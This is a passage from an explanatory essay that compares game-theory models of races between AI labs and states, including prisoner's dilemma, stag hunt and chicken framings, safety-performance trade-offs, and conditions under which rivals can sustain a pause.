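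This would make openness most useful early on, when nobody is sure which approach will work, and most dangerous near the finish. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this change in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the US could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take and was putting enormous resources into the work. It later carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Einstein, like Rotblat, came to regret his part in the race, and said he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

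Another of their cases is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the US built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961, when the US had 40 long-range missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Credible information about Soviet strength might have prevented much of the race.

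These cases illustrate the model but don't test it very well. The missile race was largely about the number of weapons, whereas the model is about the safety of a new technology. The paper presents South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case of closely matched rivals, but South Africa was far behind the superpowers.

The models also differ on whether a large lead is safe. In Armstrong and colleagues' model it is always safe, because a distant follower gives up. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a trailing state waits to catch up before using a risky technology if the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the trailing state is capable, it may take the risk without waiting. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention a related result by Stafford and others, in which a larger gap lowers risk when enmity is low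 and raises it when enmity is high.

People in a laboratory also seem to gamble when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested whether players respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind made them more likely to choose Unsafe. But the players put only their own company in danger. A company that is already losing has less to lose from its own collapse, which isn't true of a disaster that would reach everyone.

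Secrecy can also make restraint hard to maintain, as Fudenberg and Koh found in a 2026 model of two firms that can hide their capabilities.

### Racing for a prize with negative value

A firm can also take risks by giving its safety work too little money, staff and computing power. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first. Safety work delays AGI but lowers the risk that it leads to "doom", the paper's term for an existential catastrophe.

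Suppose the industry has a fixed amount of computing power. A single firm that owned all of it would have less reason to hurry, like the lab without a rival in the two-lab example. If several firms each own part of it, each moves some of its resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster, even though the total computing power is the same.

In the model, firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market grows past a critical number of firms. Beyond that point, they keep racing even though they have cut safety so far that achieving AGI has negative expected value for them.

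An example with invented numbers shows how taking such a risk can be rational. Suppose that a successful AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it, that every firm loses 200 if any firm causes a disaster, and that 60% of attempts would end in disaster. A firm that builds AGI first has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 200 = −80, which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody built AGI. But if a rival builds it first, the firm's expected payoff is −0.6 × 200 = −120. The firm is therefore 40 better off building AGI first than letting a rival do so.

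Dziuda explains why firms would still race: "Because other firms are racing" (UChicago Harris, 2026). A catastrophe would affect each firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology and ask for regulation while investing billions in it. A rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure on each firm to keep up, so a company can sincerely want the rule and still race without it. But a company that exaggerates its fears could behave the same way, so we can't tell from this behaviour which companies are sincere.

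The critical market size also determines how extra resources affect risk. Extra resources always bring AGI closer. With few competitors, they can also make it safer, because firms put some of them into safety, but in a crowded market they raise the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with two or three firms and reduce it in one with ten.

In the example, the advantage of being first is 0.4 × 100 = 40. It would still be 40 if each firm lost 2,000 in a disaster instead of 200, because a firm suffers that loss whether it or its rival goes first. The loss from a catastrophe cancels out of the rivals' decision in the same way in Tan's model of when to deploy AGI, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Tan calls the conditions in which the rivals deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe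 enlarges this region, because deployment is worthwhile in fewer cases but the rivals are no more willing to wait.

This result depends on the risk being the same whatever the firm does. If the firm's own choice affects the risk, the size of the disaster matters again. Suppose three firms are racing with a 60% risk of disaster, and a fourth would raise it to 62% by joining. Joining gives the fourth firm a one-in-four chance at a prize of 100 if there is no disaster, which is worth 0.38 × 100 ÷ 4 = 9.5. If the firm would lose 200 in a disaster, the extra risk adds 4 to its expected loss, so it joins. If it would lose 500, the extra risk adds 10, so it stays out. Emery-Xu and colleagues likewise find that a larger average loss from disaster never lowers expected safety and can raise it.

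Tan's conclusion seems reasonable for the last stage of a race, when somebody is about to deploy and the only question is who. Tan has this stage in mind, and assumes that the rival will accelerate and that second place is worth almost nothing. The conclusion is a weaker guide to earlier decisions, such as whether to start a project or how much to spend on safety.

### Does each extra rival add risk?

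Polborn is one of the three economists who find that more firms make the race riskier, but he reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an earlier paper of his own, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025). In that paper's model, each player decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions improve a player's chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions anyone chooses. A single developer would be fairly safe. Two rivals are usually the worst case, and adding more rivals reduces the recklessness.

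Players with more rivals have less reason to loosen restrictions, because a small advantage improves their chance of winning by less. When N players are evenly matched, the gain from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 with two players, 0.16 with five and 0.09 with ten. The danger to the player hardly changes, because a catastrophe it causes will destroy it whether or not it was going to win.

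In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a careless team that loses the race does no harm. As the number of rivals grows, a team has less to lose from being careless, so it takes more risks. Which model fits AI better depends partly on whether a lab in second or fifth place can cause a disaster. If it can, perhaps because a dangerous system escapes during testing, Polborn's earlier result becomes more relevant. The 2026 paper adds the effect of dividing a fixed pool of resources, which the earlier one leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each lab races harder when there are more labs, assuming that adding labs doesn't by itself change the industry's total hazard.

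In Polborn's earlier model, if one player has loose restrictions, the others gain by loosening theirs to match, since the risk is already there and caution only makes them more likely to lose. All the players therefore end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the player most willing to trade risk for victory. Persuading the other players to fear a catastrophe more would not lower that level. Having no restrictions is also always an equilibrium, although Polborn thinks players may coordinate on a safer one.

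Rivals' restraint also depends on how decisive a small advantage is. In Polborn's model, players abandon all restraint if a small advantage is almost certain to win the contest, even when the prize is trivial compared with the harm they would suffer in a catastrophe.

Under pressure, people may accept a risk they once rejected. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, recalled thinking it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. He later set a limit of about three in a million on that chance, and the project continued when calculations put the risk slightly lower. Polborn calls that precision "pure fantasy", because the real danger was that the physicists had chosen the wrong model. He suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic estimate.

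### Safety that turns into speed

Less expensive precautions don't always reduce the danger, even when rivals take risks because precautions slow them down. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a hypothetical case in which researchers find an inexpensive way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it. A few years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

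In the safety–performance trade-off model, which Robert Trager developed with four co-authors, each level of safety has a maximum performance that a developer can reach. After a breakthrough, the developer can have more safety with the same performance or more performance with the same safety, and competition pushes it towards performance. This is a case of risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity has become safer. Cyclists with helmets may ride a little faster but usually keep most of the safety benefit, while competing AI developers may lose all of it.

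A small addition to the model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how a free safety technique can leave the risk unchanged. With d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the follower's is 0.2. Suppose the technique adds 0.1 to every project's chance of avoiding disaster. If the teams changed nothing else, the risk would fall from 60% to 50%. But the follower compares each project's total safety, including the 0.1 from the technique, so it will still overtake if the leader's total is above 0.4. The leader therefore has to reduce its own precautions from 0.4 to 0.3, the follower reduces its own from 0.2 to 0.1, and the risk is still 60%.

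The offset stops once the technique adds 0.2, because the follower then has no precautions left to cut and can't go any faster. Any further improvement makes the outcome safer. If the technique adds 0.5, the leader can keep precautions of 0.2 and still win, so its project is 70% safe.

Some breakthroughs aren't offset at all. Suppose a new technique halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, so that its score is c − s/2. A capability lead of 0.2 now lets the leader be 0.4 safer than the follower without losing. The follower is indifferent when s − 0.4 = 0.5s, so the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk falls from 60% to 20%. The leader gives up as much speed as before but gets twice as much safety. In this model, a technique that reduces the speed lost to each additional precaution is more useful than one that gives every team the same protection without slowing it down.

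In the model of Trager and his co-authors, safety improvements always reduce risk when developers are already at a performance boundary, where going any faster is prohibitively expensive. Surprisingly, this means safety research may help most when companies care least about safety. Reckless companies are already near the boundary, so they can't use a safety improvement to go much faster. Fairly cautious companies have room to speed up, so a small improvement may not reduce risk, and only a large one is sure to.

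In the model, a safety breakthrough can make things worse, but only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the contest has a particular mathematical form. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is very unlikely in practice. A more ordinary complication is that safety research may lead to new technology that moves the performance boundary. Even companies that had reached the old boundary would then use some of the benefit to go faster, though probably less of it than companies that were never near it.

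The model shows that a complete offset is possible, but it doesn't tell us how large a real offset would be. The size depends on how much speed a given technique frees up, how close the race is and whether customers will accept the extra risk. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. A carmaker that used all its safety gains to improve performance might lose customers. AI developers have less reason to worry about losing customers if the main danger is to people who never bought the product.

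The same paper measures the conflict between safety and performance with a parameter θ. If θ is 0.5, a 10% increase in performance means that the same safety budget buys about 5% less safety. If θ is zero or negative, a developer can improve performance without this "safety tax".

A government that subsidises computing power for the developer that cares most about safety may not make the race safer. The developer can spend the savings on performance, and its competitors will respond to a stronger rival. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* finds that such a subsidy doesn't reliably improve safety unless the favoured developer cares a good deal more about safety than its competitors do.

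## Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Commentators often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. The two-lab example is a prisoner's dilemma only because of the numbers used in it. Changing L, the loss each lab would suffer in a disaster, can by itself turn the example into a different game.

If its rival plays Careful, a lab gets 50 by playing Careful and 0.85 × 100 − 0.15L by playing Fast, so Fast is better if L is below about 233. If its rival plays Fast, the lab gets −0.15L by playing Careful and 0.80 × 50 − 0.20L by playing Fast, so Fast is better if L is below 800. This limit is higher because the rival has already created most of the risk and the lab would add only 5 percentage points.

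| Cost of a disaster (L) | Best response to Careful | Best response to Fast | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below about 233** | Fast | Fast | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **About 233 to 800** | Careful | Fast | Stag hunt |
| **Above 800** | Careful | Careful | Careful is dominant |

Chicken doesn't appear in the table because the first Fast lab creates most of the risk there. Suppose instead that one Fast lab creates a risk of only 5%, while two still create 20%. This could happen if a lab with a clear lead had time for some tests but two labs tied for the lead had none. A lone Fast lab then gets 95 − 0.05L and its Careful rival gets −0.05L. Fast is the best response to Careful when L is below 900, and Careful is the best response to Fast when L is above about 267, so the game is chicken between those values. With L = 400, for example, a lone Fast lab gets 75, two Careful labs get 50 each, a lone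 Careful lab gets −20 and two Fast labs get −40 each.

More generally, let r₁ be the risk with one Fast lab and r₂ the risk with two. Fast is the best response to Careful when L < 50/r₁ − 100, and the best response to Fast when L < 50(1 − r₂)/(r₂ − r₁). So to classify a real race, we would need to know how much risk the first Fast lab creates, how much the second adds, and how bad a disaster would be.

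### What would help in each game

In the prisoner's dilemma, assuring a lab that its rival will be Careful doesn't give it a reason to be Careful too. With L = 100, a lab that could watch its rival being Careful would still gain 20 by going Fast, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 20 for going Fast would make mutual caution stable, and a penalty of more than 35 would make Careful the better choice whatever the rival did.

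In a stag hunt, both labs can choose Careful without a penalty for going Fast, but each must be confident enough that the other will be Careful too. With L = 300, Careful is the better choice only if the rival is more than 71% likely to choose it. That threshold falls to 44% with L = 400 and 15% with L = 600. Inspections are valuable here because they can provide the missing confidence. Treating a stag hunt as a prisoner's dilemma could do harm, since a lab that thinks its rival is bound to go Fast will go Fast itself.

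In chicken, a reputation for caution hurts a lab, because if Lab B is sure that Lab A will be Careful, B goes Fast. Each lab gains by convincing the other that it can't stop, perhaps by promising investors victory or signing contracts that are expensive to break. If both labs commit themselves this way, they get the worst outcome. An agreement for both to be Careful still needs a penalty for breaking it (more than 25 when L = 400). The labs could instead agree on which of them goes ahead and how it compensates the other.

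When Careful is dominant, the labs need only understand the danger. A treaty would add little.

### Would a state gain by racing alone?

Most of the policy debate concerns states. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes a view it calls "AGI Racing". Supporters of this view assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the case in 2024. That year, a commission that advises the US Congress on China also recommended an AGI programme like the Manhattan Project. *Against racing to AGI* represents the racing view with payoffs that make a prisoner's dilemma: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back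 alone.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states put their own survival first. It argues that these same assumptions make racing a bad choice. Nuclear-armed rivals that expect to be dominated have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that can defeat any army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. And the few people who controlled it could use it to overthrow their own government. A state has to survive all three dangers to win. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all three would be about 51%.

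Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone (reading the column player's payoff first in their table, as their argument requires). With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do so. The threshold is this low because the payoff for mutual restraint is so much higher than the others.

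The weak point is the low payoff assigned to racing alone. A state whose rival has truly stopped could build superintelligence slowly and test it far more, so the risk of losing control would be smaller than in a race. The rival might still attack when it found out. The danger of a coup would also remain, although leaders who expected to control the system themselves might not see that as a drawback.

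Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they add that outsiders could verify and audit limits on development. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained.

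A forum post from 2026, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, works out how large the risk has to be. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. If one side builds it, the result is worth W to that side with probability 1 − p, and costs everyone D with probability p. Building alone is then worse than mutual restraint when

p > W/(W + D).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, p must be above 50% for mutual restraint to be stable. The threshold falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include how much a side would suffer by losing the race, because in this model fear of defeat is a reason to race only if the other side is racing. However, the post assumes that life without superintelligence is a neutral outcome. As a commenter points out, someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might regard a long pause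 as a heavy loss.

### RAND's models

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), puts the two sides of this dispute into one model. Two countries each choose baseline or accelerated development, and exactly one of them will build AGI. That country gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the slower country's chance of building AGI is x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c.

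Accelerating against a baseline rival raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is more than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is less than c, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. If A is 100, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 100 = 30, so restraint is stable only if c is above 30. If second place is worth 50 instead of 0, the gain falls to 15, so restraint is stable once c is above 15.

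Whatever the values, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, because it will bear c either way. Abraham and colleagues dismiss chicken as unrealistic because in their model it would require, for example, that slower development improved a country's chance of being first. But this follows from their assumption that a second accelerating country adds no risk. They suggest relaxing that assumption in future work. Doing so could produce chicken even when accelerating still helps a country win and still does harm, as in the two-lab example with its 5% and 20% risks.

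In another version of the model, the countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress in every round until AGI arrives. Suppose each country sticks to one policy throughout, and the gain from accelerating exceeds c by 10. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint is stable as long as baseline development earns at least 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 10 more per round. A long wait for AGI therefore makes restraint easier, but only if rushing is bad for ordinary business. It may well not be, because rushed products can also win customers.

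*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the US and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each sabotages the other. Root finds that the prospect of "wonder weapons" or preemptive strikes makes competition worse, and that existential risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. In both RAND papers, a large enough shared danger can end the prisoner's dilemma.

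### Why a shared danger may not restrain anyone

Tan reaches the opposite result in the model where the damage from a catastrophe cancels out of each rival's decision. Let V be the value of AGI, I the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe, and D the damage to each player if it isn't. If the winner takes everything, deploying first is better than letting the rival do so when V is above I/π. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π. With I = 10, π = 0.5 and D = 100, these thresholds are 20 and 120, and the "suicide region" lies between them. Doubling D raises the second threshold to 220 and leaves the first at 20.

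The models disagree because Abraham and colleagues ask whether a country would start accelerating if its rival held back, whereas Tan assumes the rival will accelerate. In a stag hunt, racing is the best response to a racing rival, and Tan's calculation shows that this can still be true when the potential catastrophe is worse. Tan contrasts AGI with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. An AGI race would be more like that standoff if waiting led the rival to wait too.

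### How much is winning worth?

All these results depend on the gap between first and second place, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the gap is as large as racers think. A country whose AI is 15 generations ahead might be able to dominate another, but a lead of one generation might not be enough. A large lead may also be hard to keep. In 2025 AI companies couldn't reliably stop a capable state from stealing their models, and a state about to lose could sabotage or bomb data centres.

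The usual reply is that AI will soon improve itself so quickly that a small lead becomes a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid improvement would also make AI harder to control, and a state that has lost control of its AI hasn't won anything. This seems to be a good reason to lower the expected value of winning, but a less convincing reason to think that no state could get far ahead. They call the question of whether one could an open one.

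The two-lab example shows how much the gap between winning and losing matters. If there is no disaster, let the winner now get 70 and the loser 30, instead of 100 and nothing, with L still at 100. Two Careful labs still expect 50 each, but a lone Fast lab now expects 0.85 × 70 − 0.15 × 100 = 44.5, so a lab no longer gains by going Fast when its rival is Careful. The Careful rival of a Fast lab expects 10.5, less than the 20 it could get by going Fast as well. The game has become a stag hunt, even though neither lab fears a disaster more than before.

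Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their own payoffs in a similar way. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the advantage is doubtful. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, so racing is no longer strictly dominant. But it is never worse than restraint in this table, and any doubt that the rival will show restraint makes racing the better choice. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers. Still, their case holds only if racing alone is worth even less than 3 or if a state's restraint can influence its rival.

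| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **"AGI Racing" view** | Race | Race |
| **Katzke and Futerman** | Hold back | Race |
| **Abraham and colleagues** | Race if the gain in expected prize exceeds c | Race |
| **Tan** | Outside the model | Deploy first if AGI is valuable enough |
| **Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum** | Hold back | No firm position |

Most of the disagreement is about the middle column. Few of these writers consider a state that would hold back even if its rival raced, as a lab does in the two-lab example when L is above 800.

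### Four strategic worlds

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, do allow for that possibility. Two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause, and four quantities determine what they do:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the size of the frontrunner's lead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W.
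- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states and can be greater than 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how often the weaker side wins.

If both states choose the same policy, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing multiplies a state's odds of beating a pausing rival by e^(0.15/σ), but if the racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. When σ is 0.1 and the states are level, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

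Let q be a state's chance of winning when both choose the same policy. Its best response to a pausing rival is to pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))(1 − q) − 1,

and its best response to a racing rival is to pause if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − q) − 1.

For states that are level, the formulas give these thresholds. The last row replaces the 15% risk with 5%.

| | A joint pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is dominant if C is above |
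|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **W = 1, σ = 0.2** | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| **W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1, risk of 5%** | 2.9 | 5.2 |

Below the lower threshold, both states race, in a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between the thresholds, the states face a stag hunt, in a world called Trust. Above the higher threshold, both pause, in a world called Safe Harmony.

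The remaining world, Subversion, occurs only when there is a capability gap. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The frontrunner is likely to win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, while the laggard is unlikely to win without cutting corners. The laggard then wins 38% of the time, so the overall risk of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race.

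Roussel and colleagues associate Preemption with nearly level states. Their formulas, though, imply that a joint pause is harder to agree on when one state has a moderate lead. Level states can sustain a pause if C is above 1.6, but with a gap of 0.2 the laggard will join only if C is above 3.6. This gives some support to an argument in Lawfare that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. It also fits Salib's warning in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. An agreement may therefore have to offer the laggard something besides safety.

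It follows from the model's structure that a worse catastrophe, a smaller winner's advantage and a larger role for luck each make a pause easier to sustain, but the positions of the boundaries depend on assumed numbers. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose median estimate for human extinction is often around 5%. In one large survey, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes about that bad. But the survey questions were about advanced AI in general, so we can't use them to estimate how much risk a race adds compared with a pause.

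The model also assumes that a pause (the "moratorium") removes all the risk, has no downsides and ends with one of the two states building superintelligence safely. A state that expected the pause to be permanent, or some danger to remain afterwards, would face different payoffs.

Roussel and colleagues argue that states' estimates of C are rising, and cite opinion polls, public letters by scientists and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. These sources are good evidence of growing concern, but they don't measure C or W, so they can't establish that the US and China have left Preemption.

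### When players disagree about the risk

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same dangers and benefits. If they don't, they may be playing different games. Suppose two labs both put L at 400, but Lab B thinks the risks of going Fast are half what Lab A thinks they are. Lab A puts the risk at 15% if one lab goes Fast and 20% if both do, so it sees a stag hunt. Lab B puts these risks at 7.5% and 10%. For Lab B, going Fast against a Careful rival is worth 0.925 × 100 − 0.075 × 400 = 62.5, more than the 50 from mutual caution. If the rival goes Fast, going Fast is worth 5 and staying Careful is worth −30. Lab B therefore sees a prisoner's dilemma and goes Fast whatever it expects Lab A to do.

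If Lab A knows this, it goes Fast too, even though it values that outcome at −40. Better inspections of Lab A wouldn't help, because Lab B would go Fast even if it were certain that Lab A was Careful. Evidence about the danger might help if it persuaded Lab B.

Two leaders who agree on the risk can also face different games because they disagree about the stakes. If both put the chance of doom at 10%, then by the forum post's formula, a leader who thinks doom is 20 times as bad as winning is good faces a stag hunt, while one who thinks it is four times as bad faces a prisoner's dilemma.

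Worse, fear of a catastrophe can make a player race harder if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. In Tan's model, the benefit of deploying first grows by D(π_self − π_rival), where D is the harm from a catastrophe and each π is the probability that a side's AI is safe. Tan calls this the saviour premium. Suppose each side thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has 40%, though they can't both be right about whose is safer. If D is 100, the premium is 20. With a deployment cost of 10, each side would rather deploy than let the other do so, even if AGI had no economic value. If D doubles, so does the premium.

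### How expecting a race can start one

In a stag hunt, a mistaken belief about a rival can be enough to cause a race. In the two-lab example with L = 300, each lab needs to be at least 71% confident that the other will be Careful. If both are 80% confident, both are Careful. Now suppose a false rumour that Lab B is rushing lowers Lab A's confidence to 60%. Lab A expects 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 20 = 16 from Fast and 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 45 = 12 from Careful, so it goes Fast. Lab B sees this and goes Fast too, which makes the rumour true even though neither lab wanted a race.

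In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US believes it would have a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it built. It also believes that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20% chance that China will, which it considers equally disastrous. The US therefore builds, but it would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. A Chinese government with the same fears about the US would build for the same reason, and each would do what the other had feared.

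Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing overlook how a state's choice influences its rival's. Suppose, using their final payoffs, that a rival is 80% likely to hold back if a state holds back, but only 20% likely if the state races. Restraint is then worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 and racing is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The argument works only if the rival can see the restraint and would rather match it than exploit it. That assumption is reasonable in a stag hunt but not in a one-off prisoner's dilemma.

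Beliefs about what winning the AI race would bring can be as dangerous as beliefs about a rival's plans. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that US adversaries may take extreme preventive action if they think AI will give the US a decisive advantage, even if it never could. Patell and Guest suggest that the US could make itself safer by demonstrating that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries.

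## When can rivals hold back without an enforcer?

Rivals sometimes keep agreements that nobody could force them to keep. One reason is that they expect to go on dealing with each other.

Suppose the two labs play the two-lab game in round after round, with no known last round. Each lab values a payoff in the next round at δ times the same payoff now, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. Each is Careful until the other goes Fast and then goes Fast for good, a rule known as a grim trigger. A lab that keeps to the rule gets 50 every round, worth 50/(1 − δ) in total. A lab that cheats gets 70 once and 20 in every later round, worth 70 + 20δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the rule is at least as good as cheating when

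δ ≥ (70 − 50)/(70 − 20) = 0.4.

A lab gains more from cheating if the other lab is slow to notice. If the other lab takes k rounds to find out, the cheater collects 70 in each of them, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ 0.4. This means δ must be at least about 0.74 if detection takes three rounds, and about 0.91 if it takes ten.

A brief punishment can be enough to deter cheating. A lab gains 20 by cheating, then loses 30 in each round that both labs are Fast. If δ is at least 0.67, one round of retaliation deters cheating, and both labs can be Careful again afterwards. Under a grim trigger, a single misunderstanding would instead start a permanent race. Even patient labs may not cooperate, because if each expects the other to be Fast in every round, both being Fast forever is still an equilibrium.

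### When the race can end

A lab that discounts next year's profits by 10% has a δ of 0.9 for a one-year round. By the formula, cheating would not be worthwhile for that lab even if its rival took eight years to notice. These conditions therefore look easy to meet in a long race, but an AI race may not last eight years.

Suppose there is a 50% chance each year that a third company wins or a disaster destroys the industry, whatever the two labs do. The effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and a lab gains by cheating if it can hide it for more than about 14 months.

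A decisive win for the cheater is worse, because it removes the punishment. Let w be the chance that one round of racing alone gives the cheater a permanent lead, so that it collects 70 a round from then on whatever its rival does. Cooperation now requires

δ ≥ 0.4/(1 − w).

If w is 0.5, δ has to be at least 0.8. If w is above 0.6, no amount of patience is enough.

A disaster also ends the game before the punishment arrives, but the cheater loses its own future payoffs too. If any disaster in the two-lab example ended the game, the required δ would fall slightly, from 0.4 to about 0.37, because a lab that went Fast would be risking all its later payoffs. But a risk of disaster that exists whatever the lab does weakens cooperation, because a lab that expects the industry to be destroyed soon has few later payoffs to lose.

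### Keeping pace with safety

In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace, the economists Fudenberg and Koh published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which models how firms might slow down without government help. In the model, two firms can each choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full racing) and change it at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.

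There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. When either is above it, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. The rate at which such a disaster arrives may rise with the distance above the threshold. The danger comes from systems that already exist, so a pause doesn't end it until safety catches up.

A firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). Here α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, β measures how much it loses from its rival's, and α is larger than β. Pacing means raising capability at speed g, in step with the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth.

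These two quantities separate three regions. The last column of the table uses invented numbers, with α = 0.6, β = 0.4, g = 0.5 and time in years. For simplicity, the disaster rate is the same everywhere above the threshold.

| Disaster rate | Equilibria | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Racing only | Below 0.10 a year |
| **In between** | Racing and pacing | 0.10 to 0.30 a year |
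| **Above (1 − g)α** | Pacing, but not constant racing | Above 0.30 a year |

A rate of 0.10 means roughly a 10% chance of disaster in a year spent above the threshold, and a rate of 0.30 means about 26%.

When the risk is low, firms cannot sustain any promise to pace forever. A firm that races can never fall behind, so it is sure to get at least as much as it would from joint racing, which is more than it would get from joint pacing.

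At intermediate risk the firms are in something like a stag hunt. Both would rather pace, but slowing down doesn't help against a rival that will never slow. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm slightly in the lead gets 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit rate if it races straight away, but only 0.3396 if it paces until its rival catches up and then races again.

When the risk is high, a firm benefits from slowing down even if its rival always races. The leading firm determines the level of danger, so it can stay safe for a time by going slowly until its rival catches up.

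The pacing strategy doesn't rely on punishment. A firm that is behind races to catch up. The leader may go some distance above the threshold, but then pauses until its rival or the threshold reaches it. Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then move with it. If they are level but above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them, unless it is too far behind. This strategy is an equilibrium whenever joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing, that is, when the disaster rate is at or above the lower boundary. Threatening to race forever after any departure from the strategy doesn't widen the range of risks at which permanent pacing can last.

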